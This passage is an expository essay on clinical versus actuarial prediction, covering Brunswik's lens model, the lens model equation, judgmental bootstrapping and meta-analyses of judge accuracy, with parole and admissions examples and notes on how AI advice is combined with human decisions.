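# Lens models, judgmental bootstrapping and clinical versus actuarial prediction, and what they imply for human-AI decisions

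## Cues, outcomes and the ways of combining a person with a formula

The question of clinical versus actuarial prediction is whether a person or a fixed rule should combine several pieces of information to forecast an uncertain outcome. Research began in the 1920s with prisoners on parole and spread to psychiatric diagnosis, university admissions and bank lending. Psychologists compared experts with simple statistical formulas, tried to explain the differences, and looked for ways to use the two together. The same question arises whenever an AI system produces a prediction and a person has to decide what to do with it.

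The Pennsylvania parole board is a typical case. In the late 1970s it considered prisoners with a maximum term of two years or more once they had served half of it. Prison staff wrote a recommendation, a case analyst reviewed the file, an interviewer met the prisoner and made a final recommendation, and the board decided. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) reports that interviewers saw 1,035 prisoners between October 1977 and May 1978. The board reached a final decision on 743 of them, paroled 84.7% of those, and departed from the interviewer's recommendation only once. The interviewers also rated each prisoner's prospects under supervision, risk of future crime, risk of dangerous crime and potential for assault. Researchers then followed the parolees for a year.

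The number of previous convictions, the type of offence and the record of broken prison rules are *cues*, the information available when someone makes the judgment. What the parolee does after release is the *criterion*, the outcome that the judgment is supposed to predict. The interviewer is the *judge*, a term for anyone whose predictions researchers study, including loan officers and professors. When a judge combines the information in their head, alone or in discussion with colleagues, psychologists call it *clinical judgment*, even outside medicine. A *formula* is any fixed rule that always gives the same prediction for the same cues. Using a formula is also called mechanical prediction, and a formula derived from recorded outcomes is *actuarial*.

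The criterion is rarely simple to define. Pennsylvania counted a parolee as a failure for a return to prison, absconding, a new crime or arrest, or a technical breach of the parole conditions. About a quarter failed within the year. Berk (2016), in *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions*, studied the same board more than thirty years later and counted any new arrest within two years. By that measure, 58% of prisoners released after their first hearing failed. The prisoners may have differed too, but the definition and the longer window alone could change the failure rate a great deal. Under any definition, researchers can observe the criterion only for the people the board released.

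### Measuring accuracy and fitting a formula

The arithmetic is easier to follow with a graded outcome than with a yes-or-no one, so the next example is a graduate school's admissions committee. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) uses a rating that professors later gave each student as the outcome, from 5 (outstanding) to 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty). The five students below are imaginary, and the only cue is their undergraduate grade average.

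| Student | Grade average (cue) | Committee's prediction | Later rating (criterion) | Fitted formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2 | 1 | 1.4 |
| B | 3.4 | 5 | 2 | 3.0 |
| C | 3.2 | 1 | 3 | 2.2 |
| D | 3.8 | 3 | 4 | 4.6 |
| E | 3.6 | 4 | 5 | 3.8 |

The usual measure of accuracy is the correlation between predictions and criterion. It runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the predictions rise in an exact straight line with the outcomes and 0 means there is no linear relation. To get the committee's correlation, we subtract the average prediction (3) from each prediction and the average rating (also 3) from the student's later rating, then multiply the two differences. The five products are 2, −2, 0, 0 and 2, which add up to 2. We then add up the squared differences for the predictions and for the ratings, which gives 10 each, and divide 2 by √(10 × 10) = 10 to get .20. Psychologists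 call this number the *validity* of the predictions, or the judge's achievement, and write it r<sub>a</sub> for a judge. Its square, here .04, is the share of the variation in the ratings that the predictions account for.

Correlation is unaffected by constant errors, so a committee could rate every student two points too high and keep the same validity. Remus and Jenicke objected in 1978 that it also doesn't reflect how serious different mistakes are, such as rejecting a good student while admitting a marginal one. Dawes answered that a school wants the best applicants for a fixed number of places, so it needs a good ranking, and correlation reflects ranking well. That reply is convincing for admissions but weaker for parole, where a board has no quota to fill and must decide whether each prisoner's risk is low enough. A board could rank prisoners well and still release far too many or far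 too few.

Linear regression is the standard way of building a formula from past cases. It produces a weighted sum,

predicted criterion = b<sub>0</sub> + b<sub>1</sub>X<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>2</sub>X<sub>2</sub> + … + b<sub>k</sub>X<sub>k</sub>,

where the X's are the cues and the b's are the weights that make the squared prediction errors, added up over all the past cases, as small as possible. No other weighted sum of the same cues correlates more highly with the criterion in those cases. For the five students the answer is 3 + 4 × (grade average − 3.4), which gives the last column of the table.

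With several cues, the weights act as exchange rates. Dawes asks the reader to compare an applicant who has 750 on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an American admissions test, and a grade average of 3.3 with another who has 680 and 3.7. Most people would agree that a strength on one cue should make up for a weakness on the other, but which applicant is ahead depends on the rate. If a tenth of a grade point is worth 20 test points, the second applicant is ahead, 80 points to 70. If it is worth 15, the first is ahead, 70 to 60. A committee that weighs the two files in conversation also uses some exchange rate, without knowing which, and may use a different one later in the day.

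The fitted formula's predictions correlate .80 with the ratings in the table, against .20 for the committee. The comparison is not a fair one, because the formula's weights were derived from those same ratings, while the committee had to predict them. Regression can fit chance patterns in a sample, especially when there are few cases and many cues. Dawes and colleagues explain that k useless cues will by chance alone account for about k/(n − 1) of the variation among n cases, which is a quarter for one cue and five students. A common correction removes this chance share from the squared correlation, (.64 − .25)/(1 − .25) = .52, which lowers the correlation to .72. With four cues the chance share reaches 1, so the regression would reproduce all five ratings perfectly even if the cues were irrelevant.

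A more direct safeguard is *cross-validation*. Researchers fit the weights on one group of cases, then measure the correlation on a separate group without changing the weights. Dawes did this with a rule for screening out weak applicants to the University of Oregon's psychology department, testing it on the next year's applicants before the department relied on it. Rules with weights set in advance, such as a count of favourable signs, don't have this problem because their weights aren't fitted to the sample.

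### Collecting information and combining it

One of the first formulas in the field was a simple count of this sort. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes how Burgess listed 21 factors, such as the nature of the crime, the man's age and his previous offences, and counted for each man the ones that expert opinion held to be favourable or unfavourable. People chose the factors and wrote the files, and only the last step, combining the 21 facts into one prediction, was mechanical.

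The debate over clinical and actuarial prediction is about how data are combined. Grove and Meehl separate this from the kind of data used, since either a person or a formula can combine hard or soft data. A psychologist who looks over a page of test scores and forms an opinion is combining hard data clinically. In 1941, Wittman used a 30-item scale to predict how people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock. Some items were plain facts, like the duration of the illness, but others were soft data, such as a psychiatrist's view of whether the patient's character was more "anal" or more "oral". The method was still actuarial because a fixed rule added up the ratings.

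Much of the heat in the controversy comes from confusing how information is collected with how it is combined. Someone can believe that experts are indispensable for noticing things, such as what to ask in an interview or what is odd about a file, and still doubt that they should combine the information afterwards. The two steps can't always be separated cleanly, though. Dawes and colleagues concede that an overall impression, or "gestalt", might count either as another input or as already an act of combination, and that a person has coded nearly every input to a formula. For example, an interviewer's rating of a prisoner's potential for assault is a cue if it goes into a rule with other facts, but a clinical prediction if it alone decides the matter.

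Promising to "use both" does not settle what to do when a person and a formula disagree. Grove and Meehl imagine a dental school where an equation predicts that an applicant, Jones, will do well and the dean's committee, using the same facts, predicts that Jones will do poorly. The school has to either admit or reject Jones. A decision-maker can use both only by deciding in advance what happens when they disagree.

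### Five arrangements

*The person alone* is the oldest arrangement. Pennsylvania used it in the 1970s. Interviewers saw the prisoner and the file, and their recommendation in effect became the decision.

*The formula alone* leaves a person no say in the individual case. Louisiana has come close to this since 2024. A state law allows only prisoners rated low risk by a computerized score called TIGER to go before the parole board. According to ProPublica, no other state uses such scores to bar people from parole automatically. The board still votes on the prisoners who get a hearing. The Louisiana Board of Pardons and Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) also mentions people whose score rules out parole but who leave prison on a date that the law fixes for good behaviour. Before the law, the board had used TIGER since 2018 as one consideration among several, and in 2021 it paroled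 a man with a moderate rating after hearing about his work in prison. In 2024 the state cancelled the hearing of another man with the same rating and a similar record, as ProPublica reported in April 2025.

*A model of the person* is also called judgmental bootstrapping, which Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, defines as regressing an expert's forecasts on the information the expert used. (Statisticians use "bootstrap" for an unrelated resampling technique.) Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, sets out the steps. A judge makes predictions for a batch of cases, each described by the same numerical cues. A regression then finds the weights that best reproduce the *judge's predictions*, not the outcomes, and the resulting formula handles cases in the judge's place. For the imaginary admissions committee, the formula would be 3 + 2.5 × (grade average − 3.4). The committee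 gave student B a 5, but the formula gives B a 3.0 because it leaves out whatever else raised the committee's rating, whether a shrewd reading of a letter or a good mood. The method needs no record of outcomes. Goldberg had in mind people like the psychologist at a suicide prevention centre, who rates callers every day but rarely learns what happened to them.

*A formula that takes the person's judgment as an input* requires the person to judge every new case. Pennsylvania could have put the interviewers' ratings in an equation with the number of convictions and used data on past parolees to estimate how much weight, if any, the ratings deserved.

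Pennsylvania later adopted the arrangement in which *a person sees the formula's output and decides*. From 2010 on, Berk developed forecasts for the board with random forests, a machine-learning method that combines the votes of many decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data. For each prisoner, board members received one of three forecasts (no new arrest, an arrest for a nonviolent crime, an arrest for a violent one) and a label of low, medium or high reliability. They could ignore both, so they kept the *final call* (the step that fixes the decision) and the power to *override* the formula (to replace its prediction in a particular case).

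This last arrangement is the usual one where AI advises people today. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them in medicine, and describe the normal design in high-stakes work as the algorithm advising and the human having the final say. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a review of 105 studies, also found that the user typically makes the final decision. Both reviews looked for studies of people working with a system, so neither can show how often software decides alone. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) gives the common justification that regulations and ethical principles hold humans accountable for consequential choices, so the human decides even where the algorithm performs better. *As Confidence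 Aligns* (2025) describes other systems, including some in which the result depends on how far human and AI agree and some in which the AI decides under human supervision.

### The psychologists behind the debate

In work published between 1943 and 1957, Egon Brunswik pictured perception as a lens, because people have no direct access to an object's size or distance and must infer it from fallible cues. (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues point out in *Brunswik's Lens Model* that the image came from Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider.) Paul Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, compared experts with formulas and set out rules for making the comparison fair. In 1955 Kenneth Hammond applied Brunswik's lens to clinical judgment, in a study of ten psychologists who estimated patients' IQs from an inkblot test. This line of work led in 1964 to the lens model equation, which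 splits a judge's accuracy into parts. Lewis Goldberg asked in 1970 when a model of a judge would predict better than the judge. Robyn Dawes, whose 1979 article is the source of the two applicants above, asked how much it matters whether the weights in a formula are the right ones.

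## The lens model: splitting a judge's accuracy into parts

The imaginary admissions committee predicted students' later ratings with a validity of .20. It may have relied on the wrong cues or treated similar files differently, or the files may contain little information about success in graduate school. The validity alone doesn't show which cause is responsible. Training would help a committee that relies on the wrong cues, but not one whose files hold no useful information. Psychologists distinguish these cases with the lens model, which was originally a model of how people see.

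### Brunswik's picture

Egon Brunswik studied perception in Vienna and, from 1935, in Berkeley. Someone judging how far away a hill is can use cues such as the size of its image on the retina and the sharpness of its outline. More distant hills usually make smaller images and look blurrier, but a small hill also makes a small image, and mist can blur a near one. The observer has to combine these fallible cues into one impression. Brunswik drew this process as lines that spread from the object to the cues and then converge on the impression, much as a glass lens gathers light rays that have spread from a point.

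Kaufmann and colleagues explain the modern version of the drawing, which has the criterion on the left, the judgment on the right and the cues in a column between them. The line from a cue to the criterion represents the cue's *ecological validity*, or how strongly it is actually related to the criterion. The line from the cue to the judgment represents *cue utilization*, or how strongly the person's judgments follow that cue. Lines between the cues show how they are related to each other. For example, a distant hill tends to have both a small image and a blurred outline. An arc over the top joins the criterion to the judgment and represents the judge's achievement, r<sub>a</sub>, which is the strength of the relation between the two. Brunswik also marked "stray causes", such as the mist, which disturb the cues, and "stray effects", which disturb the judgment.

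Because several cues point to the same thing, one can stand in for another that is missing. Brunswik called this *vicarious functioning*. He attributed some errors to the observer, whom he regarded as an imperfect machine, but he thought the unreliable link between objects and cues mattered more. So a full account of a judge's mistakes has to describe the environment as carefully as the person.

Brunswik took the image of the lens from Heider. Wolf (2003), in *Fritz Heider and Egon Brunswik*, traces it to a 1926 paper in which Heider wrote that a lens "collects and focuses the diversity coming from one unit". In a 1930 paper, Heider described the layers between a thing and a person's experience of it and noted that the signals in the middle are replaceable, an early form of vicarious functioning. Brunswik published a provisional lens model in 1934 and the full one in 1952, with a note crediting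 both papers. In his notebooks, Heider complained that Brunswik treated cues as separate atoms and added them up, like someone translating with a dictionary and no grammar. Wolf thinks this is unfair to Brunswik, whose cues can replace one another, but the complaint fits the later statistical version of the model much better.

### Ten psychologists and seventy-eight patients

Hammond, a student of Brunswik, was the first to use the lens model outside perception. In his 1955 study, which drew on the doctoral research of his student Todd, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. These estimates were compared with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, report that the median clinician's estimates correlated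 .47 with the IQ scores. When the clinicians could also read what the patients had said during the test, the median rose to .64.

Most earlier studies of clinicians reported only an accuracy figure like .47. Hammond also examined the environment. He took the four Rorschach scores with the highest validity and used regression to find the weighted sum that best fitted the patients' IQs. This sum correlated .479 with IQ. The typical clinician had therefore done almost as well as the best possible weighting of those four scores, even though the regression's weights were fitted to the same IQs it was predicting. The correction for chance from the last section lowers .479 to about .43, which is below the clinicians' median. The clinicians' accuracy was low mostly because the inkblot scores contain little information about IQ.

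Hammond then fitted a separate regression to each clinician's estimates. The clinicians used different scores. Some relied on scores unrelated to IQ, and others neglected useful ones. To check that the regressions described the clinicians, Hammond fitted them on 39 patients and used them to predict each clinician's estimates for the other 39. The median correlation between predicted and actual estimates was .85. He proposed treating the clinician as "an instrument to be understood in terms of a probability model".

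In a second study from the same group, Herring, another of Hammond's students, asked clinicians to judge from psychological tests how patients would respond to surgical anaesthesia. There was no objective record of the response, so the study had no criterion. Hammond could still compare a physician's regression with a psychologist's to see how far the two agreed. This design, which uses only the right half of the lens, became the most widely used version. It shows how a judge uses the cues, but not whether the judgments are accurate.

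### Deriving the equation

In 1964 Hammond, Hursch and Todd published a way to split achievement into parts, and that same year Ledyard Tucker put the formula in the form researchers still use. The derivation requires only regression and correlation.

The investigator starts with a set of cases and records the cues, the criterion Y<sub>e</sub> (e for environment) and the judgment Y<sub>s</sub> (s for subject, the person studied) for each one. To simplify the algebra, the investigator rescales both Y's to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. This changes no correlation and makes r<sub>a</sub> equal to the average product of Y<sub>e</sub> and Y<sub>s</sub>.

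Next come two regressions on the *same cues and the same cases*, one for the criterion and one for the judgment. Each regression divides its Y into a fitted part, which is a weighted sum of the cues, and a residual, which is whatever the weighted sum misses:

Y<sub>e</sub> = Ŷ<sub>e</sub> + e<sub>e</sub>

Y<sub>s</sub> = Ŷ<sub>s</sub> + e<sub>s</sub>

R<sub>e</sub> is the correlation between the criterion and its fitted part, and R<sub>s</sub> is the correlation between the judgment and its fitted part. Since each Y has a variance of 1, the fitted part of the criterion has a standard deviation of R<sub>e</sub>, and the residual has a standard deviation of √(1 − R<sub>e</sub>²). The same holds for the judgment, with R<sub>s</sub> in place of R<sub>e</sub>.

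Multiplying the two sums and averaging over the cases gives four pieces:

r<sub>a</sub> = avg(Ŷ<sub>e</sub>Ŷ<sub>s</sub>) + avg(Ŷ<sub>e</sub>e<sub>s</sub>) + avg(e<sub>e</sub>Ŷ<sub>s</sub>) + avg(e<sub>e</sub>e<sub>s</sub>).

Both middle pieces are zero. Least-squares regression leaves a residual that is uncorrelated with every cue, because if it were correlated with a cue, changing that cue's weight would reduce the error further. Each residual is therefore also uncorrelated with any weighted sum of the cues, including both Ŷ<sub>e</sub> and Ŷ<sub>s</sub>.

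An average product of two variables centred on zero equals their correlation times their standard deviations. Let G be the correlation between the two fitted parts, and C the correlation between the two residuals. The two remaining pieces then become the lens model equation:

**r<sub>a</sub> = G R<sub>e</sub> R<sub>s</sub> + C √(1 − R<sub>e</sub>²) √(1 − R<sub>s</sub>²)**

This is an identity, so it holds exactly for any set of cases and doesn't assume that the judge thinks in weighted sums.

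The admissions committee is a small worked example. The only cue was the grade average, and the regressions in the last section were 3 + 4 × (grade average − 3.4) for the later ratings and 3 + 2.5 × (grade average − 3.4) for the committee's predictions.

| Student | Later rating | Fitted from grades | Residual | Committee's prediction | Fitted from grades | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
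| A | 1 | 1.4 | −0.4 | 2 | 2.0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 5 | 3.0 | +2.0 |
| C | 3 | 2.2 | +0.8 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| D | 4 | 4.6 | −0.6 | 3 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| E | 5 | 3.8 | +1.2 | 4 | 3.5 | +0.5 |

Here R<sub>e</sub> is .80 and R<sub>s</sub> is .50. G is 1, because with a single cue the two fitted columns must rise and fall together. The linear part is 1 × .80 × .50 = .40, twice the committee's actual validity. The products of the residuals sum to −2, which makes C equal to −.385 and the residual part −.385 × .60 × .87 = −.20. Together the two parts give .40 − .20 = .20, as before. The committee's departures from the grades were mostly in the wrong direction, especially for student B, whom it rated 5 and who later earned a 2. With only five students, that could easily be bad luck.

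### What raises and lowers each term

R<sub>e</sub>, the predictability of the criterion, is a property of the task. It rises when the cues are better or the outcome is recorded more carefully. It falls when luck plays a large part in the outcome or when the cases are all alike, as when a school admits only applicants with excellent grades and then studies how well grades predict success among them. If a judge uses the recorded cues linearly and has no other information, the judge's accuracy cannot exceed R<sub>e</sub>.

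G, or matching, measures whether the judge's weights are in the right proportions. Suppose grades and test scores are uncorrelated cues on the same scale, and the outcome depends twice as much on grades. A judge who instead counts test scores double still has a G of (2×1 + 1×2)/(√5 × √5) = .80. A judge who ignores test scores reaches .89. A judge who uses weights of the right size but treats high test scores as a bad sign has a G of .60. If the two cues correlate .5 with each other, the judge with reversed weights reaches .93, because a student who is strong on one cue tends to be strong on the other. A high G can therefore mean that the judge knows the task, or only that the task produces a high G even when the weights are wrong. The psychologist John Castellan criticised the usual reading of G on mathematical grounds in 1973 and again in 1992.

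R<sub>s</sub> is usually called consistency, which can be misleading. It falls when a judge gives different answers to identical files, but it also falls when the judge applies a rule with perfect consistency and that rule isn't a weighted sum, such as preferring middling values to both extremes, or when the judge responds to something the investigator never recorded. The surest way to test whether a judge is consistent is to show them some cases twice.

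Two judges can reach the same accuracy for different reasons. If R<sub>e</sub> is .70 and C is 0, a judge with nearly perfect weights (G = .95) who applies them inconsistently (R<sub>s</sub> = .60) has a validity of .40. So does a judge who applies poor weights (G = .60) consistently (R<sub>s</sub> = .95). The first judge needs a checklist or a formula, and the second needs to learn which cues matter. If a fixed rule replaces a judge and applies the judge's own weights, R<sub>s</sub> becomes 1 and the validity is G × R<sub>e</sub>.

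### What C can mean

C is the hardest term to interpret. A positive value means that when a judgment differs from the weighted sum of recorded cues fitted to the judgments, the outcome tends to differ in the same direction from the weighted sum fitted to the outcomes. The judge may, for example, know about a curved relationship or a combination of cues that a weighted sum can't express, such as test scores that stop mattering above a certain level. Or the judge may have valid information that the investigator left out, such as a remark in an interview.

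C alone isn't enough to separate these explanations, but an investigator can test them by changing the regressions. If adding a curved term for test scores makes C disappear, the judge was using the scores in a valid nonlinear way. If C disappears only after the investigator records what happened in the interview and adds it as a cue, the judge had information that the original cues left out. In both cases R<sub>e</sub> and R<sub>s</sub> will normally rise as C falls, because the weighted sums now include what they used to leave out. C could also be positive without any insight by the judges if professors who sat on the admissions committee later wrote the ratings used as the criterion, since their first impressions could affect those ratings.

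The evidence on when C is large fits the idea that C can reflect unrecorded information. In *Determinants of linear judgment*, a working paper, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) found that C averaged .03 in studies where the experimenter gave judges the cue values and .13 in studies where judges had to find or infer them. It averaged .03 for novices and .17 for experts. The experts' C contributed only about .06 to an average validity of .49, because the lens model equation multiplies C by two square roots that shrink it.

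Hammond's clinicians may also have had a positive C. Even if a clinician's weights had matched the environment perfectly and R<sub>s</sub> had been .90, the linear part would have been only .479 × .90 = .43, slightly below the typical clinician's accuracy of .47. This is rough arithmetic on medians, but it suggests that the clinicians noticed something in the inkblot records beyond the four scores.

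A judge may have something to add even when C is near zero, because the judge's residual mixes any valid insight with random lapses, which lower the correlation. If a tenth of the variation in the residual reflects insight and the rest is noise, C can't exceed √.10 = .32, even when the insight explains everything that the cues missed. In many laboratory tasks, C is also close to zero because the experimenter creates the criterion by adding random noise to a weighted sum of the cues, which leaves nothing more for a judge to find.

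### Average accuracy across studies

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) pooled 78 papers written between 1954 and 2006. These covered 259 "environments", meaning tasks or experimental conditions, with an average of 19 people in each and almost 320,000 judgments in all. On average, r<sub>a</sub> was .55, G was .81, R<sub>e</sub> was .79, R<sub>s</sub> was .80 and C was .05. The median C was zero, partly because they entered a zero wherever an experimental paper didn't report C. A revised version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (*Psychological Bulletin*, 2008), covered 249 environments from 86 papers and had the same broad conclusions.

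Since G and R<sub>s</sub> are almost equal and enter the product in the same way, the average judge lost about as much accuracy through imperfect weights as through inconsistency. Differences in validity between studies were more closely related to G. In the 2007 sample, validity correlated .77 with G, .52 with R<sub>s</sub> and .40 with R<sub>e</sub>. People matched the weights about as well in noisy environments as in predictable ones. In field studies, though, judges were more consistent where the criterion was more predictable (a correlation of .52 over 45 environments), so an unpredictable task may lower a working professional's accuracy through both R<sub>e</sub> and R<sub>s</sub>.

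People matched the environment's weights less well when they had more cues. In the 2007 paper, mean G was .88 with two or three cues and .71 with more than three. Consistency stayed the same. Mean validity was .63 with two cues, .55 with three and .51 with more than three, though only the difference between the two-cue tasks and the largest tasks was statistically significant. When there were more than three cues, judges who worked out the cue values themselves did better than judges who were given them (.62 against .46). They matched the weights better (.80 against .67) but were less consistent (.75 against .83). Part of a judge's skill may lie in reading the raw material, and judges can't use that skill when the experimenter gives them the cues as finished numbers.

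Experts did no better than novices overall. Their mean validity was .49, against .56 for novices, but the difference was not significant. Their mean G was also lower, .68 against .83. But the experts faced harder tasks. Once Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for differences in predictability and in C, experts and novices matched the environment equally well, and the experts were more consistent.

### Which feedback helps people learn

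In most of these experiments people practised, so Karelaia and Hogarth could compare the first and last blocks of trials. Validity rose by .18 from .41 over an average of 103 trials. The experimenters gave three main kinds of feedback. *Outcome feedback* gives people the true answer after each judgment, *cognitive feedback* shows them the weights they have been using, and *task information* shows them how the cues actually relate to the criterion.

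In the 2007 analysis, task information improved performance more than practice without feedback did, but outcome feedback and cognitive feedback did not. The equation suggests why outcome feedback helps so little. With R<sub>e</sub> at .79, the best weighted sum of the cues still leaves about 38% of the variation in the criterion unexplained, so sound judgments often turn out wrong and careless ones turn out right. Someone who adjusts after every miss will be reacting to noise. Earlier work that Karelaia and Hogarth cite found that outcome feedback helps in simple tasks with two cues. But in uncertain tasks it can hinder people.

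Task information has a modest advantage. People who received it improved by .35 on the product G × R<sub>s</sub>, compared with .28 for people who received no feedback and .17 for those who saw outcomes, but they also started from the lowest level and had the most room to improve. After Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for the starting level and other features of the tasks, the advantage in G × R<sub>s</sub> was roughly .1. They found no significant effect of any kind of feedback on validity itself.

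Most professionals work without this sort of training. Mean validity was .44 in the 67 environments that offered no chance to learn and .60 in those that did. People who had just practised the task many times therefore raised the overall average considerably, to .55.

### Correcting for measurement error

Random error in a measurement weakens its correlation with anything else. An IQ test gives somewhat different scores on different days, so even a psychologist who knew each patient's true intelligence could not predict the scores perfectly. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, tried to remove this effect. The basic correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measurements' reliabilities. A reliability is the correlation between repeated measurements of the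 same thing. If judgments and test scores each have a reliability of .90, an observed correlation of .40 becomes .40/√(.90 × .90) = .44.

The analysis covered 31 studies with 49 judgment tasks and 1,055 judges. It excluded studies in which people received feedback or could learn during the task.

| Sample | r<sub>a</sub> | G | R<sub>e</sub> | R<sub>s</sub> | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), all 259 environments | .55 | .81 | .79 | .80 | .05 |
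| Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), 67 environments without learning | .44 | .70 | .72 | .77 | .09 |
| Kaufmann and colleagues (2013), uncorrected | .39 | .63 | .73 | .77 | left out |
| Kaufmann and colleagues (2013), corrected | .45 | .77 | .81 | .85 | left out |

The uncorrected figures are close to those for Karelaia and Hogarth's environments without learning. The two analyses share many studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, but it still supports a validity of around .4 for people who judge without training.

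Whether .45 is a better estimate than .39 depends on the question. Correcting for error in the criterion seems fair, since a judge isn't to blame for a flawed test. But Kaufmann and colleagues also corrected for the unreliability of the judges. A doctor's inconsistency affects patients, so the uncorrected figure is the better guide to how well people actually perform. Many of the reliabilities were also assumed. Where a medical study reported none, the analysis used an average of .73 from other research, and in education and psychology it used .90 for the judges. For students judging in education, the corrected consistency came out above 1, which is impossible for a correlation.

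Differences between fields were larger than the effect of the correction. Uncorrected validity was lowest in psychology, at .22, where the tasks included predicting violence. It was .39 in education, .40 in medicine and .50 in business. The judges in psychology were consistent (R<sub>s</sub> = .79), and their criterion was about as predictable as the one in medicine (R<sub>e</sub> = .68 against .67). They differed from judges in the other fields in their low G of .38, which means they applied the wrong weights quite consistently. G was only .17 among the psychology experts, though that figure is based on four tasks and 59 judges. Adjusting for unpublished studies also changed some results greatly, cutting the corrected validity for experts outside these four fields from .68 to .31.

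### Limits of the method

The regressions give each judge one fixed set of weights for all cases. Brunswik thought people switch between cues, relying on the outline of one hill and the image size of another, which he called vicarious functioning. A single set of weights averages out this switching. In 1964 Hammond and his colleagues reviewed how well regression had predicted clinicians' judgments and concluded that the clinicians' reasoning was nearly identical to it. Dhami and Mumpower recount that in 1996 Hammond called his emphasis on regression a "sin of commission" and pointed out that nothing in the lens model requires it. A weighted sum can reproduce a person's answers without describing how the person reached them, and researchers have since replaced it with simple non-statistical rules.

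Averages also hide differences between judges. Karelaia and Hogarth had to use the mean for each environment because few papers reported results for individual judges. In Hammond's 1955 study, some clinicians used worthless scores while others ignored good ones, so their average G would describe neither group.

Correlation and least squares also assume that the harm from an error is proportional to its square, and that a prediction that is too high is as bad as one that is too low by the same amount. Remus and Jenicke's objection about admissions, that some mistakes are more serious than others, applies here too. Karelaia and Hogarth suspect that these assumptions fit field settings badly and that some of their results might change under different ones.

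Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tasks, which look unlike real ones. They made up 208 of the 259 environments in the 2007 paper. About a quarter of them had more than three cues, compared with all of the field studies. The cues were unrelated to one another in most of the laboratory tasks but in none of the field studies. Relations among cues affect the results. In the 2007 sample, people matched the environment's weights less well when cues overlapped, even though overlapping cues make it easier to score a high G with the wrong weights. For their statistical tests, Karelaia and Hogarth treated their environments as a random sample, which they admitted was "patently a false assumption".

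Brunswik's answer to this problem was *representative design*, in which researchers sample cases from the environment as carefully as they sample people from the population. Hammond and colleagues came close to it in 1987, when they asked 21 highway engineers to judge the safety of 40 real roads. The engineers worked from ten cues, such as lane width, that safety experts considered essential. Most of the cue values came from highway department records, and the criterion was each road's accident rate over seven years. Few other researchers have gone to such trouble. Hammond admitted that he had not always done so himself, because he feared ending up "isolated and ostracized" in his field.

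## Experts against formulas given the same information

The lens model equation suggests why a formula might beat an expert. A judge who has only the recorded cues has a validity of G × R<sub>e</sub> × R<sub>s</sub>, while a regression on the same cues has a validity of R<sub>e</sub>. With Karelaia and Hogarth's averages, that is .51 for the judge and .79 for the regression. But, as with the admissions committee, the regression's weights were fitted to the same outcomes it predicts. In a proper test, an expert and a formula predict the same new cases, and researchers compare how often each is right. Researchers have run tests of roughly this kind since the 1920s.

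### Meehl's question

Paul Meehl had ties to both sides. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, recounts that Freud's school, with its close attention to one patient's history, first drew Meehl to psychology, and that the Minnesota faculty then trained him in strict behaviourism and statistics. His 1954 book grew out of lectures he gave in 1947, and he struggled to find a publisher.

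Meehl asked whether an expert's judgment or an actuarial rule predicts an outcome more accurately when both have the same fixed information about a case and there are only a few possible outcomes. One such question is whether a prisoner will reoffend after release. The information could include anything that had been recorded, even an interviewer's impressions. But Meehl thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions, such as how to make sense of a patient's life.

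Meehl's ground rules also required researchers to keep chance patterns from inflating the formula's accuracy, by testing it on new cases, setting its weights in advance or using a very large sample. Many later studies broke the rule about equal information, usually by giving the expert everything the formula had and more. Dawes and colleagues point out that such a study can show that the formula is better but not that the expert is, because an expert's win may be due to the extra information, and the formula might have won if it had included that information too. They found no study in which the formula had all the expert's information and more.

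Some psychologists thought comparing experts with formulas was misguided. Gordon Allport wrote in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of reoffending. In his view, the delinquent will either reoffend or not, and the pattern of his own life determines which. The medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill gave the standard reply ten years later, that if every patient were unique in the relevant sense, a doctor's experience with earlier patients would be as useless as the statistician's tables.

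Hill's reply leaves open which group's rate to apply to a person. Grove and Meehl use Meehl himself as the example. An insurer could start from the death rate for white men of 75, raise it for a damaged heart valve, lower it for a daily five-mile walk and raise it for an enlarged heart. Each rate is correct for its own group. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest group that still has enough cases to give a stable rate. Grove and Meehl concede that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because stability is a matter of degree. But an expert who relies on experience also has to decide which earlier patients resemble the current one.

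### From parole to bank lending

Burgess's 1928 study of Illinois parolees, which counted how many of 21 factors were favourable for each man, was the earliest comparison of experts with a formula that Grove and Meehl knew of. According to Recht, only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors committed another crime, against 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Most of the men fell between these extremes. To compare the formula with prison psychiatrists, Burgess predicted success for every man with ten or more favourable factors and failure for the rest. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain".

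| | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting failure |
|---|---|---|
| One psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| The other psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Count of favourable factors | 86% | 51% |

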